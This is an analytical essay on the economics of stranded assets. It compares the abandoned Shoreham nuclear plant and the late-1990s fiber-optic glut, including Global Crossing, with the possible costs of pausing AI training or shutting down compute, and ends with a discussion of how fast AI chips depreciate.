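# Where Stranded-Asset Precedents Fail to Transfer to AI Compute

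## What it means to strand an asset, and what halted reactors and unused fiber cost

A stranded asset loses much of its value before the planned end of its life because rules, demand or technology changed. The idea developed largely around American electric utilities, which in the 1990s faced possible open competition while still owing money on expensive power plants. *Electric Utilities* (Cohen, 1998), a primer for the Congressional Budget Office, defines stranded costs narrowly as the decline in the value of generating assets when the industry is restructured. The broader sense applies to any expensive equipment that loses its purpose early.

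Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem, because companies have filled large data centers with specialized chips, and a halt to AI development would leave some of them without the work their owners bought them for. The usual precedents for the cost of such a halt are the nuclear reactors that utilities abandoned before they produced power for sale and the fiber-optic cable that telecommunications companies laid in the late 1990s and then could not fill. Both episodes involved billions of dollars and left a great deal of bitterness, but the money was lost in quite different ways.

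### The terms, with one example

Suppose a company pays $100 million for a machine that earns $30 million a year after power and upkeep. It will earn that for five years, until newer machines push its revenue below its running costs. Those five years are its economic life, the period in which an asset earns more than it costs to run. Its physical life, the time until it breaks, may be longer, perhaps ten years. Its accounting life, the period over which the company spreads the purchase price in its books, may differ from both.

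At the end of the second year, a new rule bans the work the company bought the machine to do. Three more years of that work would have brought in $90 million. Work the machine is less suited to will bring in $10 million a year, or $30 million over the three years, and no buyer offers more than that. The $30 million is the machine's salvage value, which is what an asset can still earn or sell for after its original use ends.

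Leaving interest aside, there are several defensible ways to measure the company's loss. The ban cost it $60 million, the $90 million it expected less the $30 million it can still get. Its sunk cost, the money already spent that no later decision can recover, is $70 million. Over the machine's whole life, the company ends only $10 million short of the purchase price, because it earned $60 million before the ban and can still get $30 million. Press accounts of halted projects tend to report the amount spent, here $100 million, which is different from all three measures.

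The $60 million is the relevant figure for anyone deciding whether to halt something, because the sunk cost is gone whether or not the ban comes. People often overlook this distinction, and it changes how to interpret both historical cases.

In AI, the machines are mostly accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Their two main uses are training and inference. Training produces a model. Many accelerators run together, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on large quantities of data. Inference runs the finished model for users, for instance when a chatbot answers a question.

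The cost of a pause depends heavily on which kind it is. In a single-developer training pause, one company stops training frontier models (the most capable of their time) while its rivals continue and its existing models stay in service. In an industry-wide training pause, all frontier developers stop training while inference continues. In a compute shutdown, operators switch off large clusters, or a rule bars those clusters from most AI work, including inference. Each successive kind leaves less other work for an idle chip and fewer potential buyers, which lowers its salvage value.

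### Shoreham: a finished reactor that never sold power

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a privately owned utility, built the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant on the north shore of Long Island, New York, to serve a territory where LILCO was the monopoly supplier. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) traces the plant's finances from the first proposal to the dismantling of the reactor.

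LILCO announced the project in April 1965 and expected to spend between $65 million and $75 million. Two years later it chose a 540-megawatt unit at $124 million. In 1969 it enlarged the design to 820 megawatts and raised the estimate to $217 million, and by 1973, when construction began, the estimate was $560 million. Crews completed major construction in 1983. The final cost was $5.6 billion, ten times the 1973 estimate. LILCO attributed most of the increase to design changes made to meet stricter federal safety rules. But $2 billion of the total, almost 36 percent, was carrying costs, the interest on money borrowed for a plant that was not yet earning anything, so delay accounted for a good part of what Long Island later paid.

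A lack of local consent, rather than engineering trouble, ultimately kept Shoreham closed. The backup diesel generators failed during a test in 1983, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed low-power testing in 1985 and full operation in April 1989. A reactor also needed an emergency evacuation plan, and Suffolk County pulled out of LILCO's plan in 1983. Residents resented the plant's cost and LILCO's response to Hurricane Gloria, which cut power across the island in September 1985. The Chernobyl accident followed in April 1986. That July, the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA) to close the plant and gave it the power to take over LILCO.

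LILCO and Governor Mario Cuomo reached a first settlement in 1988 and a final one in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported that under the first, LILCO would hand over the plant for $1 and receive guaranteed rate increases of 5 percent in each of the next three years. No American utility had previously abandoned a completed nuclear plant before it opened. The plant received its full operating license after LILCO had agreed never to operate it.

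By April 1995 LIPA had sold only about $873,000 of Shoreham's assets, less than two cents for every $100 of construction cost. That August it hired a contractor to sell whatever else was worth removing. The New York State Comptroller put the closure, decommissioning and property costs at about $965 million, including $115 million to dispose of contaminated fuel and $418 million in taxes and payments in lieu of taxes. On these figures, the plant's salvage value was well below zero.

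LILCO had made this worse by running the reactor at up to 5 percent of capacity in August 1985. Its managers thought a full license was likely and that further delay would only add to the cost. The brief test contaminated the fuel and the connected systems with radioactivity, so the unused power station now needed a nuclear cleanup.

LIPA also looked for another use for the plant. Its consultant judged that converting it to a 413-megawatt gas-fired station was feasible and would cost at least $215 million, and projected that customers would save $247 million to $799 million between 1991 and 2013. LILCO objected that Long Island would need no new capacity until at least 2005 and that a new station would be cheaper than a converted one. The State Energy Office agreed about the date, and LIPA postponed the conversion. A second proposal, for a high-speed ferry to New Haven, Connecticut, failed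 when Suffolk County's budget office calculated that the service would take more than eight years to turn a profit. Ten years after the low-power test, the site still had no productive use.

### How the bill reached LILCO's customers

An ordinary company that builds a useless plant has to absorb the loss or go bankrupt. LILCO was a regulated utility, so it might be able to recover the cost from its customers instead. Such a utility receives an exclusive right to sell electricity in an area, and in return it must serve everyone there and accept prices set by a public commission. *From Streetcars to Solar Panels*, an article on the history of American stranded-cost policy, says shareholders expect the company's obligation to invest to be matched by an obligation on customers to pay. The payments return the investment over a reasonable period and provide a profit on whatever part has not yet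 been repaid.

The commission's calculation for a given year looks roughly like this:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + this year's repayment of past investment + (allowed rate of return × investment not yet repaid)

Under the formula, a utility can recover the cost of a plant that never produces electricity if the commission allows that cost into the last two terms. Cohen notes that some state commissions let utilities recover the cost of uncompleted reactors and others refused. In an unregulated market, the owner would have no such recovery, because an abandoned reactor brings in no revenue and has only its salvage value.

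New York's Public Service Commission split Shoreham's cost between LILCO's stockholders and its customers. In December 1985 it ruled that management's errors had caused $1.4 billion of the cost and barred LILCO from charging customers for that part, so stockholders had to absorb it. LILCO gave up the plant, which it could not run, but kept the right to collect the remaining $4.2 billion from Long Island electricity customers over 40 years. It recorded this right in its accounts as a "regulatory asset".

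That claim proved valuable. At the end of 1994 customers still owed $3.5 billion on it. That year Shoreham accounted for 32 percent of the average bill, or $424 for a residential customer and $3,735 for a commercial one. LILCO's average price was the highest in the country, at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour against a national average of 9.3 cents. Stockholders also went without dividends for five years, a loss LILCO valued at about $1 billion, although the company could deduct part of the $1.4 billion from its taxable income. By 1995 some of its securities had regained an investment-grade rating. LIPA eventually took over LILCO and the debt. *Crazy Facts About the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, a piece on a local Long Island website, reports that officials expected to pay off the last $1 billion or so by 2033.

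LILCO had already spent the $5.6 billion by 1988, so that figure doesn't measure the cost of closing Shoreham. In the law that created LIPA, legislators acknowledged that customers would probably face steep rate increases to pay for construction even if the plant went into service. The closure itself cost the value of the electricity Shoreham would have produced, minus the expense of producing it, plus the cost of closing the site earlier than planned. Nobody needed the extra capacity for years, so the lost electricity was probably worth much less than the construction bill, although a working reactor would also have saved fuel at other plants. Most of Long Island's grievance was about a bad investment, and the closure added to it.

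Losses on other halted reactors were divided differently. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, defaulted in 1983 on $2.25 billion of bonds for two cancelled reactors, after Washington's supreme court ruled that several utilities backing the bonds had no legal authority to repay them. The SEC (1988), the federal securities regulator, called it the largest default of publicly issued securities in history. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* put the bondholders' eventual recovery at about 10 cents on the dollar. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned two half-built reactors at the V.C. Summer site in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and their customers paid much of that.

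The Washington assets were as worthless as Shoreham, but the loss fell on the lenders once the court had blocked recovery from the utilities' customers. Regulated recovery is a legal arrangement that can fail. Utilities have since tried to settle in advance what their biggest customers will owe, through large-load tariffs that often include minimum bills and exit fees.

In the 1990s, estimates of stranded costs for the whole American utility industry were much larger than those for any single plant. Cohen reported that many exceeded $100 billion. A Resource Data International study published in Public Utilities Fortnightly estimated $202 billion, including $86 billion for nuclear plants. These were forecasts of how competition would affect plants that were mostly still running, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of halted projects, but they show how much money can depend on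 a change in the rules alone.

### Fiber: a network built for traffic that had not arrived

Optical fiber carries data as pulses of light through strands of glass. A buried strand carries no data until a company attaches lasers and switching equipment to its ends. The industry calls a strand with that equipment "lit" and one without it "dark".

The US fiber-building boom ran from about 1996 to 2001. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened markets to new companies, the internet was growing quickly, and the cost of sending a bit of data through fiber was falling exponentially. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000. According to the paper, changes in technology and regulation made the market very hard to forecast, and the forecasts were badly wrong.

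At the start of the 1990s, AT&T, MCI and Sprint owned most of the long-distance fiber in the United States, and a gas pipeline company, Williams, soon joined them. In *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, Hogendorn (2004) reconstructed each company's routes from securities filings, press releases and maps, and found that there were 19 national networks by 2001. Most of the expansion came from 1998 to 2000.

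Hogendorn's study distinguishes sunk assets from those that could be reused. Rights-of-way, buried conduits and the cable inside them have no other use and cannot be moved, but a company with too many switches and lasers on one route can shift them to another or sell them. Many of the 19 networks had built very little themselves. They held "indefeasible rights of use", contracts that typically gave them space in another company's conduit, or some of its dark strands, for 20 years. Companies often swapped these rights to extend their networks cheaply.

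Excluding shared routes, the industry had the equivalent of about eight equal-sized firms in 2001. Hogendorn concludes that the excess was in the swaps and leases, not in physical construction. This is a minority view, and it does not mean that investors did well, since Hogendorn also reports that almost all of these companies were in bankruptcy in 2002. But because companies swapped and leased routes, a count of networks, or of advertised route miles, overstates how much they spent on construction.

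### How much of the fiber was idle

The most famous statistic of the crash, that almost none of the fiber was in use, makes the situation sound worse than it was. Deseret News reported the figure in a 2001 headline, *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Hardy (2002) clarifies it in a trade magazine article, *Is too much fiber not enough?*

In March 2001 analysts at the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that American networks were using 3 percent of their capacity on average. People then confused this number with the share of fiber strands that were lit, which the same analysts put at 35 percent. Average use is always low because engineers design networks for the busiest moments and keep capacity in reserve. Merrill Lynch considered 15 percent normal. Its estimate for 2002, calculated on a changed basis that included backup capacity, was 10.7 percent, or about seven-tenths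 of normal. The 35 percent lit share was within the normal range if OFS Fitel, a fiber manufacturer, was right that networks had historically lit between 30 and 60 percent of their strands.

OFS Fitel and the industry's trade association went further and predicted a shortage by the end of 2002 or in 2003. TeleChoice, a consultancy, had made a similar case in September 2001. eWeek's *Study* reported its finding that 63 percent of the routes it examined between major cities were at or near capacity, and that only four of 22 had a glut. These sources had an interest in the answer, since OFS Fitel sold fiber and the carriers had cooperated in TeleChoice's study. Falling prices suggested a surplus instead. According to one carrier cited by Deseret News, the price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell 85 percent, from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million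 in 2001. In early 2004, one of the largest network owners was still describing a worldwide surplus. The glut was real, in that many routes had too much capacity and revenue was far too low to cover the debts, but the popular picture of a network 95 percent empty is wrong.

### Global Crossing

That network owner was Global Crossing, a Bermuda company that set out in 1997 to build an independent worldwide fiber network and sell capacity to other carriers. It laid cables across the Atlantic and around South America, and its shares were worth about $50 billion at the height of the boom. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a post on a network operators' forum by someone consulted in the later litigation, recalls that Global Crossing assumed demand would roughly double each year. That was close to the actual growth rate and less than the most extreme forecasts of the period. According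 to the post, the company failed because it also assumed that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fiber, cable ships and permits, but many rivals obtained them and entered the market.

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002, listing $12.4 billion in debts and $22.4 billion in assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing Purchase Effort Dies*. Two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, offered to buy control, but the creditors turned them down that May. The auction that followed drew only three credible bids because the business was still deteriorating while bidders looked at it, CRN's *Bankrupt Global Crossing Being Sold For $250 Million* reported. The same two companies won with $250 million, which CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less* put at a third of their original offer. After a hearing on August 9, 2002,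 the bankruptcy court approved the sale in its *Order Pursuant to Sections 105(a) and 363 of the Bankruptcy Code* (2002).

Hutchison later withdrew, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia completed the purchase alone in December 2003. It received 61.5 percent of the reorganized company, and former creditors received the other 38.5 percent, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11* (2003). The old stockholders got nothing. At that price, all the new company's stock was worth about $407 million, less than 2 percent of the $22.4 billion in assets listed two years before. The $22.4 billion was a book value, not the cost of construction. The creditors' position is a firmer guide to the loss. Converge Digest (2003) reported that the bankruptcy had reduced long-term debt and convertible preferred stock from roughly $11 billion at the end of 2001 to $200 million.

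No regulator passed these costs on to customers. Global Crossing's *Form 10-K* (2004), its annual report for 2003, stated that no state in which it operated subjected it to rate-of-return regulation, the system that had rescued LILCO. Its customers also had plenty of rivals to switch to. Buyers of network capacity therefore paid low prices, while Long Islanders paid almost twice the national average for electricity.

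### What became of the cable

Global Crossing's cables kept working throughout its bankruptcy. When the company emerged, it was carrying more than five billion minutes of voice calls a month and directly linking more than 300 cities. Its undersea network spanned about 39,000 route miles. Some of its competitors had also shed their debts through bankruptcy, and others were new companies that had bought failed networks for far less than their original cost.

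The new owners could charge much less than the builders had planned to, because they did not have to recover the cost of construction. Capacity Media's *Global Crossing*, a later profile of the company, quotes an industry executive as saying that the restructurings had removed the original construction costs from customers' prices. The owners had a cheap base network to which they could add equipment as traffic grew.

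Much of the old fiber stayed unused, however. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described miles of cable from the 1990s that had never carried data, even while many companies were laying new fiber. A strand may go unused because it is in the wrong place or because better fiber is available. Builders specified fiber for 25 or 30 years, but an analyst whom Hardy quoted thought an owner might want only 10 or 15 years from it before laying something better on the same route. Faster transmission equipment also works poorly on some older glass, so a carrier may find it cheaper to run new cable even with dark strands beside it.

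The companies that built the networks had no such recovery, because a surplus of long-lived cable leaves cable layers with almost no work. Global Crossing's *Form 10-K* reports that revenue from installing fiber at its undersea cable-laying subsidiary, Global Marine, fell from $364 million in 2001 to $68 million in 2002 and $42 million in 2003.

Fiber investors as a group lost far more money than Shoreham cost. Adjusted for inflation, the debt and preferred stock wiped out at Global Crossing alone roughly equaled the full cost of building and closing the reactor. That excludes the losses of Global Crossing's common stockholders and of investors in the other national networks, almost all of which were in bankruptcy in 2002. Yet society lost much less of what the money had bought, because much of the creditors' loss was a gain to whoever used the network next. For any comparison with an AI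 pause, it also matters that public authorities stopped Shoreham from operating, while nobody ordered the fiber companies to stop. They ran out of customers and credit, and their equipment could still be used for its original purpose.

### The two cases side by side

The table converts losses to 2026 dollars using rounded multipliers for US consumer price inflation: a little over 3 for Shoreham's construction cost, about 2.2 for its closing costs and about 1.85 for Global Crossing. The Shoreham conversion is on the low side because LILCO spent part of the money in the 1970s, when a dollar bought more. The fiber figure covers only Global Crossing. It counts the reduction in the company's debt and preferred stock, without subtracting the cash and new shares that creditors received, and excludes common stockholders' losses.

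| | Reactors: Shoreham | Fiber: Global Crossing and its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Asset life | Decades; customers were to repay the cost over 40 years | Cable built for 25 to 30 years, though owners might replace it after 10 to 15; rights to use another company's fiber usually ran for 20 |
| Alternative uses | None by 1995; plans for a gas-fired station and a ferry terminal both stalled | The same use under new owners at much lower prices; lasers and switches could move elsewhere; some strands stayed dark |
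| Who paid | Customers $4.2 billion and stockholders $1.4 billion of the construction cost; customers also paid for the closure | Creditors and stockholders; cable layers lost most of their new orders; customers gained from lower prices |
| Loss at the time | $5.6 billion to build, about $1 billion to close | About $10.8 billion in debt and preferred stock at Global Crossing |
| Loss in 2026 dollars | About $17 billion to build, about $2 billion to close | About $20 billion at Global Crossing |

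## Would an AI pause be cheaper, costlier or much the same?

Unlike reactors and buried cables, AI chips go out of date within a few years, can switch from one kind of work to another, and mostly belong to a few very rich companies. Each of these differences could make a pause cheaper or more expensive than the historical halts. But chips are also housed in buildings, connected to power lines and often financed with loans, so the historical cases may still describe much of the problem.

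Very few authors have addressed the cost of a pause directly. Most of the useful arguments come from debates about whether the AI market will crash and how many years a company should take to write off its chips, but neither debate fully applies to a pause. In a crash, customers stop buying, so chips lose both training and inference work. An industry-wide training pause would stop only the training, and customers would still want inference. Forecasts of chip prices after a crash are therefore too low for a training pause, unless the pause itself caused a crash, though they fit a compute shutdown better.

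### Why a pause might be cheap

Shoreham had only one use, and years of searching failed to find a second. Accelerators are more flexible. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an analysis of ways to supply data centers with electricity, contrasts them with ordinary energy projects because computing equipment can earn revenue "immediately if deployed elsewhere". The paper assumes that hyperscalers, the few companies with very large data center fleets, constantly shift capacity between frontier training, smaller jobs and routine inference. It is about the cost of waiting for power, but the same flexibility would help an owner during a training pause.

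The closest thing to a plan for using that flexibility is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, then move chips away from research that makes models more capable. In its example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing on such research and 19 percent on serving customers. After the shift, that research gets 19 percent, customers get 51 percent, and most of the remainder goes to safety work, while the idle share stays at 7 percent. About 32 of the 45 percentage points taken from capability research therefore go to work that customers might pay for.

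Their purpose is to slow AI down, and the figures illustrate an allocation rather than forecast sales. Customers would have to want more than two and a half times as much service as before, at prices that still covered the cost of the chips. Even so, the example differs greatly from the usual image of a pause, in which data centers shut down.

Plans for an international pause on training often let inference continue. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes technical checks that monitored chips are running only approved, finished models. Lui thinks pause advocates rely too heavily on these checks, but an agreement built on them would let the approved models stay in service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a cruder tool, a limit on how fast chips can exchange data. Large training runs depend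 on very fast links between many chips, so according to the paper, a well-chosen limit would probably block them with little effect on text inference, although it might also force companies to stop generating images, which would be expensive.

Frequent replacement is a second reason for optimism. Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, described the hyperscalers as "more like supermarkets than traditional tech or industrial enterprises" in an interview for *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026). According to Brightman, they have to restock about every three years, so only about a third of their spending adds capacity and the rest is "maintenance". Brightman meant this as a warning to shareholders, but it is somewhat reassuring for a pause, because a company that has to stop training can also stop restocking. Chip owners have paid for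 only the next few years of computing, whereas LILCO had to pay for decades of electricity before it could sell any.

In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) expect slower construction to benefit developers by turning their attention back to useful applications. However, they are writing about a slowdown caused by investors becoming less willing to fund data centers, and a ban on training would put different limits on what developers could do next.

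The owners may also be able to afford a loss that would have ruined LILCO. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is a financial bubble, notes that the cloud companies have large balance sheets and several ways to earn money from AI, including cloud services, software bundles and their own productivity. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' cash and liquid assets at more than $350 billion.

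Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has come closest to claiming directly that slowing down is affordable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In November Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, a small version of a single-developer training pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, and Amodei's claim is about pacing, which in Amodei's usage does not mean halting training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the essay announcing the delay called stopping or pausing AI development "both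 infeasible and undesirable".

Some of the lost time may also be recoverable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose computing power keeps growing while it waits, so that it restarts with more than it had when it stopped. Leaving aside anything learned during the pause, the model gives:

e^(γ × new date) = e^(γ × old date) + e^(γ × start of pause) × (e^(γ × length of pause) − 1)

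Here γ is the growth rate of computing power, and the two dates are when the developer reaches a given milestone with and without the pause. If computing power doubles every year and the pause lasts one year, a milestone due one year after the pause begins arrives about seven months late, and one due three years after arrives about two months late.

That result depends on somebody continuing to buy chips throughout the pause. An owner who saves money by not buying them cannot also end the pause with a much larger fleet, so an optimist can count only one of these benefits, or part of each.

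### Why a pause might be costly

Supermarket stock loses value as it ages, and Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's Technology Policy Clinic, has argued at length that AI chips do too, in the debate over how companies account for them. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, estimate that specialized AI chips have a useful economic life of one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five or six. Amazon's Andy Jassy defends the longer figure. Kshirsagar invited corrections when he first presented the shorter one in Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*.

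If assets lose value evenly over their lives, a temporary pause of one year uses up 2.5 percent of the original value of a reactor that lasts forty years and a third of that of a chip that lasts three. If work never resumes, the chip is no longer at a disadvantage, because both assets lose whatever life they had left and the chip had less of it.

Brightman's figures suggest that the year lost to a pause could be one of a chip's most profitable. Tully reports Brightman's estimate that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, made about $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. An owner who left the chip idle in its second year could not make up that profit in its fourth.

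*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simplified test of whether AI equipment pays for itself in a given year:

AI revenue ≥ purchase cost ÷ useful life + running costs + (required return × invested capital)

The first and last terms on the right make up the capital charge, the yearly cost of holding an asset whether or not it is used. If funders require a 10 percent return on $600 million of chips that last six years, the capital charge in the first year is $160 million, of which $100 million is lost value. If the chips last three years, the first-year charge is $260 million. Switching the chips off saves electricity and some upkeep but doesn't reduce the capital charge.

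Putting the chips to other work would recover some of the lost value, though perhaps not all of it. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* values computing time lost to delay at its rental price and counts this as an extra construction expense. The paper considers that figure reasonable for hyperscalers but a likely minimum for labs that only do research training, because their own use of the chips may be worth more than the rent. A developer that stopped training and rented out its chips would lose the difference.

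A buyer of secondhand chips would gain less than the buyers of bankrupt fiber networks did. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Kshirsagar doubts that a glut of "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" after an AI crash would help newcomers challenge the technology giants, who could still afford the latest hardware. Fiber lasted for decades, so much of what Global Crossing's creditors lost became someone else's gain, whereas more of the money lost on chips might benefit no one.

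The sums are also much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of American AI investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. That would exceed the canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms relative to the size of the economy. Ramzanali finds that the hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 alone is a larger share of GDP than peak spending on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, but doesn't conclude whether it exceeds railroad spending, because estimates of the latter differ. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to pass $800 billion in 2026. That is more than 40 times what it cost to build and close Shoreham, in 2026 dollars.

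These totals overstate what a pause could strand, because much of the money is still unspent. A halt in 2027 could waste investment planned for 2031 only where companies had already signed contracts for it. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period. If that gap means the investment was unsound to begin with, people would blame a pause for some losses that were coming anyway, much as they blamed Shoreham's closure.

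A highly valued company can still fail if its revenue arrives late. Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei explaining why Anthropic would not buy $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027. If revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Amodei was talking about buying too much, but a pause could cause the same shortfall at a developer that had already ordered computing and was counting on revenue from its next model to pay for it.

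LILCO could recover most of the cost of its Shoreham plant from its customers over 40 years, but no regulator guarantees the owner of an AI chip anything similar. This doesn't make the total loss larger, since LILCO's customers paid real money, but it affects who bears the loss and how quickly. A sum that customers can absorb over 40 years would bankrupt a company that had to cover it in a single year.

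### Why the old cases might still fit

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a representative 200-megawatt training campus at $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for real estate and power infrastructure. That last third, roughly $2.7 billion, pays for assets that last much longer than chips and mostly cannot move. Hogendorn's distinction between buried conduit and movable switches fits an AI campus rather well. If the same split held across the whole projected buildout, these longer-lived assets would account for about $3.4 trillion.

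More fixed equipment lies outside the campus, and much of it belongs to utilities. Utilities are projected to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure from 2025 to 2030 as they try to meet demand from data centers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, told the magazine that if many data centers shut down, much of the local infrastructure "is probably mostly unnecessary". Peskoe is more hopeful about long-distance transmission lines and about power plants that could serve other customers, but expects some utilities to tell regulators, "we want to recover the cost of these facilities from everyone", which is close to what LILCO obtained.

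Peskoe's warning was about a market crash, and among AI pauses it applies most directly to a compute shutdown. If a training pause only shifts chips to inference, the data centers keep buying electricity and paying for the lines that deliver it. An industry-wide pause could still leave utilities with equipment they built for data centers that never opened.

The debts may also outlast the chips. Investors now finance much of the construction through leases, joint ventures and private loans, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements expose them to "uncertain residual values", meaning nobody knows what the assets will be worth when the contracts end. Ramzanali describes how Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a separate entity to borrow for a $27 billion data center in Louisiana, relying on a purchase commitment from Meta. Alphabet's long-term debt had stayed around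 $15 billion for years but reached $49 billion by 2025. The company has since pursued a 100-year bond, which would outlast more than thirty generations of chips if Brightman is right about how long they last.

*After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali's paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, also contains the most developed proposal for what to do with stranded data centers. Ramzanali expects the weakest owners in a crash to be the separate borrowing entities and the "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing. If they went bankrupt, courts might auction their buildings, servers and on-site generators at steep discounts. Governments could buy these assets and create a public cloud, a publicly owned computing service alongside the commercial ones.

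The model is the New Deal, when the federal government set up public services such as the Tennessee Valley Authority without abolishing private competitors. Ramzanali suggests starting with the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers access to computing. Federally funded research centers, chiefly the Department of Energy's national laboratories, already run much of the pilot's public equipment. Congress could authorize them to buy stranded data centers, and state computing projects could buy some too. Ramzanali adds that government bidders should avoid pushing up the price.

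The proposal assumes that AI assets would stay useful to a new owner, as Global Crossing's cables did. That seems plausible for the buildings and their power connections, but less so for the chips. Global Crossing spent nearly two years in bankruptcy, which by Kshirsagar's estimate is most or all of a chip's economic life. A public buyer who waited for a similar case to finish might acquire a good building but outdated chips.

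Ramzanali is planning for a crash, and a pause would change who could use a public cloud. Under a training pause, the cloud could still run finished models for universities and government agencies, and perhaps train small ones. Under a compute shutdown, the rule that stranded the data center might also bar its new public owner from operating it.

### Five disputed questions

The answers diverge on five questions, and the type of pause affects all of them.

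1. How fast do chips lose value? Short lives make a temporary halt costly and limit what a permanent one can destroy. The rate could itself change, because an industry-wide pause might slow the arrival of better chips and so keep the old ones competitive for longer.

2. How much can other work recover? The relevant measure is the reuse share, the part of the capital charge that other work pays for, net of running costs, while the original use is stopped. A single developer can rent its chips to rivals that are still training. When every developer stops at once, they all have to look for inference customers at the same time.

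3. How exposed are ratepayers, the customers of regulated utilities? They have no obligation to pay for Nvidia's chips, but they may have to pay for a substation. Much depends on the terms of large-load tariffs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts nearly 30 states that have proposed or approved new rates of this kind.

4. Who absorbs the rest of the loss? A hyperscaler with a profitable advertising or software business can survive a bad year more easily than a neocloud that borrowed against its chips. The hyperscalers' wealth is less reassuring if other investors hold much of the debt.

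5. What counts as a cost besides hardware? A developer also loses time and possibly its lead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's chips could have been busy with other work for all of those six weeks, and the delay would have cost it just as much of its lead.

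## How fast AI chips lose value, and what an idle year costs

The cost of leaving an AI chip idle depends heavily on how long the chip stays worth running. Kshirsagar and Chen estimate one to three years, while chip owners assume five or six. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people quote an accounting, physical or economic life without saying which they mean.

### The lives companies choose for their accounts

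A longer accounting life raises reported profits without changing the chip. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses if depreciated over four years and $5,000 a year if depreciated over eight.

Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 give most servers and network equipment a useful life of six years. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 uses a range of two to six years. Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers to five and a half years in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs, a financial research company that quotes Meta's filing.

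In the same month, Amazon did the opposite, shortening the life of some of its servers from six years to five and citing the faster pace of AI development. The change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 expenses, according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Amazon had lengthened the life of its servers from five years to six a year earlier. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early.

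### Burry's accusation and the replies

Michael Burry, the investor whom *The Big Short* made famous, thinks all these periods are too long. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), he believes the hardware's real economic life is closer to two to three years, which is how often companies replace it. On that basis, he estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation, and so overstate their earnings, by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

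The accusation of fraud is weak. Accounting rules treat a revision to an asset's useful life as a change of estimate, which the company has to justify and auditors can examine. The rules define useful life by how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can honestly reach different estimates for the same chip.

Cooper also makes a point about resale that matters more for a pause. If one company sells a $100 chip for $50 after three years, and another runs an identical chip for six years until it is worthless, both lose $16.67 a year. Burry could be right that the big companies replace their hardware every three years but wrong about its economic life, because a buyer may use it for another three.

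Cooper does think early depreciation may be too low, for a different reason. International accounting rules require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, but American rules do not. A company using American rules can therefore assign one useful life to a whole installation, even if its chips have shorter lives than the other parts.

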